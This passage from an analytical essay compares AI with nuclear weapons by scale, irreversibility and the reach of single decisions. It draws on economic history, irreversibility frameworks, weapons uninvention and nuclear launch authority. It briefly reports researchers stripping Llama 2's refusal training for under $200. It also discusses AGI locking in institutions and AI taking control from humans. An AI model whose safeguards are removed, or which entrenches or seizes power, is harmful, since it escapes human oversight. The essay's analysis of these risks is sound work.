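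ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, describes a later study of manufacturing that found American GDP in 1890 would have been 24.8 percent lower without railways, more than five times Fogel's figure. The two studies differ on whether factories were already the right size. If they were, cheaper transport mainly reduces transport costs. The later study found that many factories were too small, so an extra dollar spent on labour and materials would have brought in more than a dollar of revenue, and railways gave these factories a reason to expand.

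### The bomb in the national accounts

Nuclear weapons hardly appear in growth accounts. The computer figures above cover only private businesses outside farming, so they leave out the armed forces. GDP does include military spending, but statisticians value defence largely by its cost, so an arsenal adds about the same amount to GDP whether it prevents a war or leads to one.

The social saving from nuclear weapons depends on what job they do. If the job is to produce explosions, the saving in 1945 was close to zero or negative, because TNT was probably no more expensive. If the job is to deter an invasion, the alternative is a larger conventional army. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons partly because matching Soviet forces with soldiers and tanks would have cost too much. If the job is to destroy an enemy's cities within an hour, there was no earlier way to do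 it, so the formula has no old price to use. None of these calculations includes the damage that a nuclear war would do to the economy.

### Points for war

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris does count military power. In Morris (2010), *Social Development*, he scores Eastern and Western societies from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE, to find out when and why the West pulled ahead. His index has four parts: the energy each person uses, the size of the largest city (which stands for organisation), information technology and war-making capacity. The society with the highest value for each part in 2000 gets 250 points, and the others get points in proportion:

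Points = 250 × (society's value ÷ highest value in 2000)

Americans in 2000 each used about 230,000 kilocalories a day, including food, fuel and raw materials, which scores 250 points. People at the heart of the Roman Empire each used about 31,000, which scores 34.

In Ian Morris's index of social development, nuclear weapons count toward the score for war-making capacity. The West's war-making score rose fifty-fold, from 5 points in 1900 to 250 in 2000, while its energy score rose two-and-a-half-fold. Rome's war-making score at its height was only 0.12. Morris doesn't score nuclear weapons separately, so we can't tell from the index how much of the increase they caused.

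The military scores also involve a lot of judgment. In 2000 the United States had more than 25 times as many nuclear warheads as China and 11 aircraft carrier groups to China's none, but the two countries had about the same number of tanks. Morris judged the West to be 20 times as strong as the East, which gives the East 12.5 points. Scores by the wargame designer James Dunnigan imply a ratio between 3 and 5, which would give the East between 48 and 76 points.

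Morris weights the four parts of his index equally because he sees no obvious reason to do otherwise. A society's score therefore rises when it becomes better able to destroy cities, just as it does when its energy supply improves. He stresses that a high score is not moral praise. The index is still awkward for comparing nuclear weapons with AI, because building an arsenal raises the score even though using it could destroy much of what the other three parts measure.

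Morris's index has no separate score for AI either. The electricity used by all the world's data centres is about 140 kilocalories per person per day, which would be worth 0.15 points. Better AI could add far more by raising the scores for information technology or war-making. Morris expected both East and West to reach at least 5,000 points by 2100, a larger rise than in all of earlier history.

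### The sharp bend after 1800

In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser compares historical events rather than technologies. He charts six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE: life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, the share of people living in democracies, and Morris's figures for energy and war-making capacity. All six change direction sharply soon after 1800.

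Before the Industrial Revolution, average life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years. Since then it has risen by about 36. World income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history was nearly as large. He had no long-run data on happiness or social life, which many people would care about most, so the comparison leaves them out.

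His measures count nuclear weapons as an improvement because he uses war-making capacity as a proxy for technology in general. He reasons that a society able to fly bombs across the world can fly passengers too. The proxy works as long as military and civilian technology advance together, but it doesn't measure how the weapons themselves affect people's lives.

Muehlhauser treats nuclear war separately, as a possible catastrophe. The Black Death killed nearly 10 percent of the world's population without changing the long-run trends. He would start to worry seriously about a lasting reversal if a disaster killed 15 percent, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. Lili Xia estimates that the smallest war between India and Pakistan would kill about 3.5 percent of today's world population, and a larger one about 28 percent. So by this test, a regional nuclear war could be either a disaster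 from which the world recovers or a reversal of the Industrial Revolution.

He also compares possible future events. A complete cure for cancer would add about 2.8 years to American life expectancy. He thinks AI capable of automating most human labour would very probably have a vastly larger effect, and so would preventing a large nuclear war. He doesn't estimate either effect or rank one above the other.

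How exceptional the Industrial Revolution looks depends on what we compare it with. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) mentions a very crude analysis that plots the size of the world economy against its doubling time, and the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, output will look flat for thousands of years and then shoot upwards. The change after 1800 would still be enormous, but we couldn't credit all of it to the technologies that arrived at the time.

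### A Richter scale without a seismograph

Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, from his book *On the Edge* (2024), puts all inventions on one list. The table summarises Silver's definitions, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

| Level | Requirement | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | An idea, then private use, then a patent or prototype | A slightly better way to brine a chicken |
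| 4 | Somebody pays for it | – |
| 5 | Important within its category | Cool Ranch Doritos |
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year | Post-it notes, the VCR |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
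| 10 | Begins a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control from humans |

On Silver's scale, as on the earthquake scale he borrows from, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below, and inventions become rarer as the levels rise. But seismologists measure how far the ground moves, while Silver doesn't name any quantity that grows tenfold from one level to the next.

The scale makes more sense as a measure of rarity. Inventions as important as those at levels 6, 7 and 8 come along about once a year, once a decade and once a century, so each level is ten times rarer than the one before. This ranks inventions, but one that is ten times rarer need not be ten times more powerful. Even the count of inventions depends on whether we treat the internet as one or as hundreds.

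Disagreements about rankings on Silver's scale are hard to settle because the scale doesn't measure a quantity. Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, at level 7 and the microwave oven at 6. To dispute this, thezvi had to use figures from outside the scale. He argues that microwaves have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, an estimate he got from the AI model Claude, while all cryptocurrencies together had a market value of about $2 trillion. These figures are crude and measure different things, but the first is close to a social saving.

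Silver's placing of nuclear weapons also mixes two standards. Electricity gets an 8 for what it has done. Silver accepts that nuclear weapons have had less obvious effects on daily life, at least in countries that they protect, but gives them a 9 in "expected-value terms" because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Expected harm requires a probability, which he doesn't give. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, nuclear experts thought extinction from nuclear war about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of eight is:

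log₁₀(8) ≈ 0.9

Choosing one group over the other would therefore move nuclear weapons by almost a whole level, which is about the size of the gap between nuclear weapons and electricity. Electricity might also rank higher if we judged it by its expected future, since AI runs on it.

Level 10 depends on who controls the planet, so it isn't ten times any quantity at level 9. thezvi thinks AI would eventually reach level 8 even if its abilities stopped improving, but he struggles to imagine it reaching level 9 and staying there. He thinks AI will be either about as important as the internet or the most important technology ever.

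### What do the 2026 figures show?

By the tests for a general-purpose technology, AI is improving quickly but hasn't yet spread through most of the economy. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that pace, reaching half of all firms would take nearly five more years, though adoption often speeds up. The survey counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised its whole business. Fogel's warning also applies, because adoption figures don't show how much better AI is than the next best option.

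Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang looked at what programmers produce. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they had found increases of up to 180 percent in coding activity but only 30 percent in software releases, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The formula for bottlenecks gives one possible explanation. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, a 30 percent rise in releases implies that coding was originally about 36 percent of the work:

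1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build and checking that it works. This assumes that both increases apply to the same programmers, which may not be true. Either way, AI would look several times bigger if measured by code than by finished products, and smallest if measured by downloads.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made an estimate in 2024 that resembles a social saving. He calculated that within ten years AI would take over or assist with about 4.6 percent of the economy's work and cut its cost by 14.4 percent:

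0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66 percent

Spread over the decade, this adds about 0.07 percent a year to productivity, close to what Crafts found for improvements in stationary steam engines between 1850 and 1870. But Acemoglu relied on studies of early AI tools, and much more capable models have appeared since. He also left out new scientific discoveries, which account for most of the growth in the largest forecasts for AI.

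### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A new model can appear overnight, but a hospital still has to test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that although about 40 percent of American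 adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

The 2026 figures on firms and software fit this account fairly well. But the delays have been getting shorter, from 80 years or more for steam to about 40 for electricity, and Crafts thought computers had affected productivity quite quickly. Offices also need no new wiring to use AI, and a capable agent could help with adoption by connecting old databases or training staff. AI developers don't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt AI before using it themselves. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast suggests that AI could advance quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy barely uses it.

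Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that even a very capable model has little economic effect until people use it. This is a good argument about benefits, which usually need millions of users, but a weaker one about harm. Nuclear weapons changed world politics within a few years although hardly any governments had them, and a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen wouldn't need anyone else to adopt the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences, partly with AI. That may work well against cyberattacks, since a company can repair its software within days of finding a flaw, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes much longer.

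## Can irreversibility be measured?

Growth accounts and adoption surveys don't distinguish permanent losses from reversible ones. For example, a vaccine that arrives a year late can still end an epidemic, but it can't bring back the people who died in the meantime. A measure of irreversibility would make this distinction, but only if someone could determine how irreversible a change is.

Verbruggen's *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to a complete inability to go back. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take three conditions for an irreversible change from his work: its effects last a long time, revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. Clearing an ancient forest meets all three conditions,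 but harvesting a timber plantation doesn't, because the owner can grow another one.

Deciding what counts as equivalent takes judgment. A timber company might accept a plantation in place of the ancient forest, while a botanist would not. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found that "irreversible" and "reversible" can carry value judgments even when scientists use them. "Irreversible" usually sounds like a warning, but health officials hope that the eradication of smallpox is irreversible.

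Since nobody can be sure that a change can never be reversed, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a weaker standard. They call a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available once it has happened. They describe two ways a technology can cause this. People may come to depend on it so much that removing it would kill many of them, as with electricity, or it may permanently alter incentives, as nuclear weapons did for wars between great powers.

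This standard doesn't specify who counts as a group. No single government could rid the world of nuclear weapons, but the nine that own them could dismantle every warhead if they all agreed, since they already have the knowledge and money. Nuclear arsenals are therefore practically irreversible for each government alone, but not for all nine together.

### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider practical irreversibility essential to any transformative change. They add two dimensions, breadth (how many parts of life change) and extremity (how large the change is for its time), and use them to define three levels of transformative AI.

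| Level | What the AI could cause | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative | The same breadth, with radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

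They suggest that surveillance systems and swarms of armed drones could reach the narrow level without further technical advances. The radical level would probably require AI that can do most economically useful work, either as one system or as many separate services.

The levels form a single scale because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose examples whose effects become broader and more extreme together. A technology with an extreme effect on a narrow part of life doesn't fit easily at any level. They also admit that these placements are subjective. For example, surveillance that kept a dictatorship in power indefinitely would change far more than policing.

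The same doubt applies to placing nuclear weapons on the bottom rung. Nate Silver ranks them above electricity, which reverses the order in the table. In 1957 the political scientist John Herz argued that nuclear weapons had undermined the territorial state, because governments could no longer protect their people by defending a border. That would be a broad change as well as an extreme one. Herz conceded in 1968 that states were proving more durable than he had expected, which favours treating the change as narrow.

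Most of the disagreement comes from judging the two technologies by different standards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define the levels of AI by what it could do, but place nuclear weapons by what those weapons have done to warfare since 1945. If we judge both by their potential, nuclear weapons move to the top level, because a large enough nuclear war could reverse the gains of the Industrial Revolution. Unlike electricity, which transformed daily life through ordinary use, nuclear weapons would reach that level only in a war their owners are trying to avoid.

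### Why a keyboard isn't as big as a bomb

Trivial things can be hard to undo too. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 typewriter patent. Many people think other layouts would be faster, though some economists dispute this. Manufacturers keep making QWERTY keyboards because almost everyone has learned the layout, and new typists learn it because most keyboards use it. This is called lock-in, when something persists because leaving it has become extremely hard.

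Verbruggen's conditions might exclude the keyboard, since other layouts are functional equivalents, but many trivial changes meet all three. For example, destroying the only copy of a bad recording is permanent but leaves nobody much worse off. Irreversibility is about how long a change will last, so a scale metric also needs to include how much the change matters while it lasts.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to combine the two. They start with a state of affairs, which could be anything from a headache to the survival of civilisation (the prevalence of QWERTY keyboards is one of their own examples), and ask how much an event changed the world's value by bringing it about:

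Change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

Significance is how much better or worse the state of affairs makes the world per unit of time. Persistence is how long that state of affairs lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which it would not have existed without the event.

Suppose that a slow keyboard layout wastes a million hours of typing a year and stays in use for 150 years. If its inventor had never sold it, an equally slow layout would have been in use for 120 of those years. The inventor is therefore responsible for 30 years out of 150, which is a contingency of 0.2:

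1 million hours × 150 × 0.2 = 30 million hours

Now suppose that a minister introduces a tax form that wastes 20 million hours a year. The next government abolishes it after ten years, and no other minister would have introduced it:

20 million hours × 10 × 1 = 200 million hours

The tax form did more harm than the keyboard, although the keyboard was locked in and the form was easy to abolish.

Contingency causes trouble when we apply the formula to a whole technology. German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and several governments looked into atomic weapons during the war. Suppose that nuclear weapons will exist for 200 years, and that without the Manhattan Project they would have appeared ten years later. The project's contingency is then 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. This is a reasonable measure of how much difference the American decision made, though it treats the decade from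 1945 to 1955 as no more important than any other. It would be a strange way to measure nuclear weapons themselves, because the more certain their invention had been, the less they would count.

If we compare each technology with a world in which nobody ever invents it, contingency is 1, and the technology's scale is its significance multiplied by its persistence. Both are hard to estimate. For nuclear weapons, people disagree even about whether the significance is positive or negative, because that depends on whether deterrence has worked. MacAskill and colleagues present this framework as a heuristic that will suit some problems better than others.

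### What would it take to undo nuclear weapons?

Persistence also depends on whether we are trying to undo a single use of a technology, the stock of devices, the knowledge of how to make them, or the institutions people have built around them.

Nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch, so an attack is irreversible for its victims from that moment. Other effects of an attack can fade. Hiroshima had regained roughly its pre-war population by the late 1950s and is now a prosperous modern city.

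Nuclear stockpiles have been easier to reduce than many people expected during the Cold War. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has roughly 12,000 now, a fall of more than 80 percent. The remaining warheads could still destroy every large city on Earth, so the danger has not fallen in proportion. The United States also stores thousands of plutonium cores from dismantled warheads, and China has been adding to its arsenal.

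South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered an end to the programme. Engineers took every bomb apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the design documents. De Klerk made this public in 1993, and international inspectors then checked his account. But South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium, which is the hardest part of a simple bomb to obtain.

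Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, places disarmament on a spectrum according to how costly and difficult it would be to rearm. At one end, a government dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and factories. Further along, it gives up all its means of producing weapons. Ritchie adds that a country with nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines could still rearm more easily than one without them, so the far end would include limits on civil nuclear technology. Even at that end, any state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, could probably do so.

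Ritchie's spectrum has a practical advantage over a yes-or-no test because it could be measured in the time or money needed to rebuild a weapon. If rearming took a month, a neighbour might have no chance to respond, but if it took five years, the neighbour could negotiate or rearm as well.

### Can people forget how to build a bomb?

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that people could, in an important sense, uninvent the bomb, contrary to the usual objection to disarmament. Textbooks and blueprints contain only part of what a weapons designer knows. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares it to riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions.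 If designers retire without training successors, this knowledge is lost when they die, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it.

Their historical evidence begins with the Manhattan Project. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the article, describes how the physicists underestimated the practical work. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had assumed the army or navy could supply a suitable gun to fire two pieces of uranium together, but they had to design one themselves.

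The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project.

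These delays don't show how much of the difficulty was a matter of skill, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. A later American case is better evidence of the role of skill. In the 2000s, engineers refurbishing an old warhead needed a classified material known as Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had lost the knowledge of how to make it, because it had kept few records and almost all the experienced staff had left. The problem cost $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year. The engineers eventually relearned how to make the material, so the loss wasn't permanent.

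MacKenzie and Spinardi expect that most tacit knowledge would vanish only after a gap of about two generations in design and production. They also give three reasons for caution. Later designers would know that a bomb is possible, which the pioneers did not. They could learn relevant skills from civil nuclear power and conventional explosives. And a group that wanted one crude bomb, and had obtained the uranium or plutonium, might not need the skills of a national laboratory.

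So the argument supports the claim that forgetting adds delay, which might give inspectors time to detect a secret programme, but not the claim that nuclear weapons could disappear for good. *Not stuck with nuclear weapons*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, points out that a technology can also vanish while people still know how to make it, as the penny-farthing bicycle did. But unlike the owner of the last penny-farthing, the only government with a nuclear weapon would have an enormous advantage.

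States could lose some weapons knowledge by accident. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so few of its working designers have seen one of their designs explode. According to MacKenzie, designers grew more confident in their computer models during a voluntary pause in testing from 1958 to 1961. When tests resumed, they found that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. Computer models are much better now, but designers can no longer check them against a full nuclear test. A state might therefore keep its warheads while slowly losing the ability to judge whether they work.

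### Institutions need maintenance

The institutions around nuclear weapons also depend on continual effort, even though they look permanent. Governments have to fund laboratories, recruit officers and persuade voters that the weapons are worth the money. Ritchie shows that some of this effort lapsed in the United States after the Cold War, a process critics called "erosion by design". Senior officials lost interest in nuclear policy, and ambitious officers saw less reason to specialise in it. The Pentagon folded its nuclear agency into a new body for which nuclear weapons were only one of four main tasks.

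Ritchie distinguishes weak from strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology, but the equipment, skills and organisations survive. In strong decline, these have deteriorated so far that rebuilding them would be very hard. The American government noticed the weak decline of the 1990s and acted before it became strong. The episode supports Ritchie's claim that such a system can break down, but also shows how readily a government that still wants the weapons can repair it.

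He thinks the most durable change would be for people to see nuclear weapons as they now see slavery or chemical warfare. Even this isn't permanent. Most governments had renounced chemical weapons by 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

### A file that nobody can recall

We can divide AI in the same way. A single use may be easy to undo, as when someone deletes a badly drafted email, or impossible, as when an agent publishes a hospital's records. The stock of running copies is easier to reduce than an arsenal, because the owner of a data centre can switch them off in minutes. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after users complained. OpenAI could make and reverse this decision because it had never released the model's weights.

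A developer that releases the weights gives up that control. In February 2023 Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers only, and about a week later somebody posted the files publicly. Meta could ask websites to take them down but had no way to find every copy. A developer also can't repair every copy of a released model that proves dangerous. It can fix the copy on its own servers, but the people most likely to misuse the model have no reason to install the fix. Safety training done before release can also be undone. Later in 2023, researchers spent less than $200 to remove most of an openly released Llama 2 model's training to refuse harmful requests.

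Released weights also complicate the uninvention argument. The skills in a trained model resemble tacit knowledge, because nobody can write them out as instructions. But anyone with the file can copy them exactly, while a bomb designer's tacit knowledge takes years to pass on. If every AI researcher stopped working, people might gradually forget how to train new models, but the existing ones would work as well as before. Capable models might even make it easier to recover lost weapons skills, which would weaken MacKenzie and Spinardi's case.

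A released model can become less important even if copies of it last forever. The LLaMA models of 2023 are now far behind the best open models, and few people would notice if every copy vanished. In the framework above, the release has high persistence, but its significance falls as better models appear. Dangerous abilities may not lose significance in this way. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would be just as useful to a terrorist ten years later, unless vaccines and other defences had improved.

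A government that controlled chips could still limit what people did with the files, but that control would weaken as chips became cheaper and engineers found ways to shrink the models.

### When switching off becomes costly

Adopting a model may become practically irreversible if people can no longer manage without it, even if its developer can switch it off at any time. Most firms could manage without one at present, but they could gradually lose that ability as they stop hiring people for the work the model does, experienced staff forget how to do it and new staff never learn.

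There is some early evidence from medicine that relying on AI can erode skill. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time before they had the tool and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, and a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. If the cause is lost skill, practice might restore it within months. Recovery would be harder in a hospital whose doctors had all trained with AI, because they would have no earlier skill to restore.

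People depend heavily on electricity, but hardly anyone wants to get rid of it, so dependence isn't necessarily harmful. Dependence on AI would matter most if people discovered a serious fault in the systems and couldn't do without them while repairing it.

### Could AI make an institution permanent?

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

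The argument starts from the ways institutions have ended. Founders die, and their successors want different things. Officials and soldiers stop obeying. Rivals invade, or a disaster destroys the archives and the people who understood them. An institution run by AI could avoid most of this. Its managers could store exact copies of the AI systems that hold its values, restore any system whose values had changed, and ask an early copy how the founders would have judged a new question. AI police and soldiers would have no children to feed and no reason to join a revolt. If the institution were already more powerful than all its rivals combined, no outsider could overthrow it.

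The claim about storage is easy to check with some arithmetic. Suppose that each stored bit has a 1-in-1,000 chance of flipping in a given year, and that a computer compares seven copies every year and restores whichever value the majority hold. An error survives only if at least four of the seven copies flip in the same year:

35 × (1 ÷ 1,000)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per year

That is about one error per bit every 29 billion years. A file with trillions of bits would need more copies, but each additional pair of copies makes an error nearly 300 times less likely.

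This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A design flaw, a malicious engineer or a convincing bad argument could affect all seven at once, and adding more copies wouldn't help. Storing values is also easier than applying them. Judges disagree about what the American constitution requires, even though they all have the same text. An AI system that never changed might fail to understand a world very different from the one it came from, but letting it keep learning might change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If an AI system's values are too, its managers could find it hard to update its knowledge without changing its values.

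Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can answer that the managers would test every update and reject any that changed the system's judgments. This would work only if the managers could recognise such a change. The whole argument also assumes that developers will learn how to give AI systems goals that the systems reliably keep, and that some group becomes dominant enough to have no serious rivals. They argue only that lock-in would be feasible under these conditions, and do not claim that it is likely.

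AI might also destroy institutions rather than preserve them. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely outcome in which AGI concentrates the economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. The two arguments are compatible, since AI could help a small group overturn a democracy and then keep the new regime in place. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention a more hopeful possibility, that radically transformative AI could undo inequalities left by colonialism that have seemed almost impossible to remove.

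Any metric that multiplies by persistence is very sensitive to small probabilities of very long lock-in. A 1-in-10,000 chance of a regime that lasts a million years contributes 100 expected years, as much as a regime that will certainly last a century. No evidence could distinguish a probability of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million, yet the choice would change the result a thousandfold. The same problem arises for nuclear weapons if we count human extinction, which is permanent.

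### The price of closing off a choice

Economists can put a price on irreversibility without looking a million years ahead. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. If people expect to learn more about its value later, building now has a hidden cost, because they lose the chance to act on what they learn. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

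Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model's weights now or in a year. Releasing them now would bring 10 units of benefit during the year. After that, the release has an 80 percent chance of bringing 50 more units of benefit and a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. By the end of the year, tests will have shown which outcome to expect.

Release now: 10 + (0.8 × 50) − (0.2 × 100) = 30

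Wait, then release only if the tests are good: 0.8 × 50 = 40

Waiting is better than releasing now, with an expected value of 40 units against 30, although both are positive. If the developer had to commit today to releasing in a year, whatever the tests showed, the expected value would be only 20. The option value, which is the value of being free to use the test results, is therefore 40 − 20 = 20 units. If the developer could recall released weights, it could release now, collect the 10 units and withdraw the model if the tests went badly, for a total expected value of 50.

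The method measures irreversibility in the same units as everything else at stake, so a locked-in keyboard layout gets a low value and a dangerous release gets a high one. But this option value depends on learning something while waiting. If the danger would appear only after millions of people had used the model, a year of private testing might reveal nothing, and the option value would be close to zero. It would also shrink if a rival was about to release an equally dangerous model. Waiting can be irreversible too, since a patient who dies during the year won't benefit from a drug the model would have helped discover.

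Option value also depends on whose options we count. A government that stores the plutonium cores from its old warheads keeps the option of rearming cheaply if relations with a rival get worse. For the same reason, the rival would feel safer if the cores were gone.

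## How far does a single decision reach?

One person's decision may close off an option for millions of others too. In 1966 Thomas Schelling used an idea close to the reach of a decision to explain what was new about nuclear weapons. He began by arguing that people could already exterminate a population before nuclear weapons existed.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling points out that Japan was defenceless by August 1945. He thinks the United States had ample means to kill everyone there through bombing, blockade, invasion and, if necessary, the deliberate spread of disease, though this would have been slow and horrible. Against defenceless people, he writes, nuclear weapons can do little that "cannot be done with an ice pick".

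One change was speed, since a nuclear war could be over in the time a person can stay awake. Schelling could imagine Americans of the 1960s killing 200 million Russians in a nuclear war, but not killing 80 million Japanese by older methods. The older methods would have taken persistence, and the fury of war would have faded long before the end.

Control of war also changed. A few people at the centre would make the decisions, politicians would have no time to reconsider them, and computer programs might take the war "out of human hands once it begins".

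Nuclear missiles let governments hurt an enemy before defeating its army. German soldiers in the First World War couldn't attack French civilians by the million until they had broken through the Allied lines. A missile flies over the lines, so even a country that is losing can destroy the other side's cities.

Schelling made the ice pick argument before scientists had studied nuclear winter, so it leaves out the famine that nuclear winter could cause. That famine could kill people in countries that took no part in the war, while an army with ice picks would have to invade those countries first. Nuclear weapons therefore let a single decision reach more people, as well as take effect faster.

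They also reduced the number of people who have to cooperate. Suppose that a massacre needs 1,000 soldiers, that each has a 1 percent chance of refusing, and that a single refusal stops it. The chance that it goes ahead is:

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000

With two soldiers instead of 1,000, the chance that all of them obey is 98 percent. The figure for 1,000 is much too low, because real armies replace soldiers who refuse, and people obey more readily when their colleagues do. Even so, a refusal is less likely to stop a leader who needs fewer helpers.

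Schelling thought a nuclear war could be slow. He imagined one in which each side could drop only one bomb a day, which would resemble a huge campaign of terrorism, with time to bargain between explosions. But he didn't think slowness guaranteed restraint. The First World War left plenty of time to think, and it still went on for four years.

### Beyond the neighbourhood

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that older ethics dealt mainly with people who were close in space and time. It required people to keep their promises and treat their neighbours well, and a person of ordinary good sense could foresee most of the consequences. In his view, modern technology carries the effects of human action to distant countries and future generations. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to predict those effects and to avoid actions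 that could end genuinely human life on Earth.

Jonas's argument also shows that measuring the reach of single decisions misses the combined effect of many small ones. He thought that sane fear could prevent a sudden nuclear war fairly easily. He worried more about peaceful technology, whose effects build up slowly because everyone takes part and benefits. Billions of people change the climate by burning fuel, for example, though none of them decides to change it. AI could have effects of this kind too. One student who asks a chatbot to write an essay changes very little, but if almost every student does so, a generation may never learn to write well.

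### An order that nobody can overrule

When a decision can be traced to a person or a machine, we can estimate five things about it: how many people it affects, how soon it takes effect, how many people can stop it, what chance there is of recalling it, and whether a human makes it. An American president's order to launch nuclear weapons is extreme on most of these measures.

The US president can ask for advice before ordering a nuclear strike but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to Congress. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

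The president may also have very little time. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide whether to fire back before the warheads land. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair (2018), a former missile launch officer, reports that a general might have to brief the president in 30 seconds and press for a decision within six minutes.

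After that, by Blair's estimate, crews could launch up to 400 missiles from underground silos in less than five minutes, and submarines in the Pacific could fire about 200 warheads in roughly 15 minutes. Bombers would need about eight hours to come within range. A president who had second thoughts could call the bombers back, but not the missiles. Senior commanders could try to cancel the launch, but Blair thinks their message would almost certainly arrive too late.

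Many people take part in a launch without being able to prevent it. *Death from below* (2025), an Economist report on missile crews, describes how two officers in each of at least two underground capsules must turn keys and levers at the same time. The arrangement ensures that no individual officer can fire a missile or block a launch. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two of them are enough. Even if each crew had a 50 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of a launch would be:

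1 − (0.5⁵ + 5 × 0.5⁵) ≈ 81 percent

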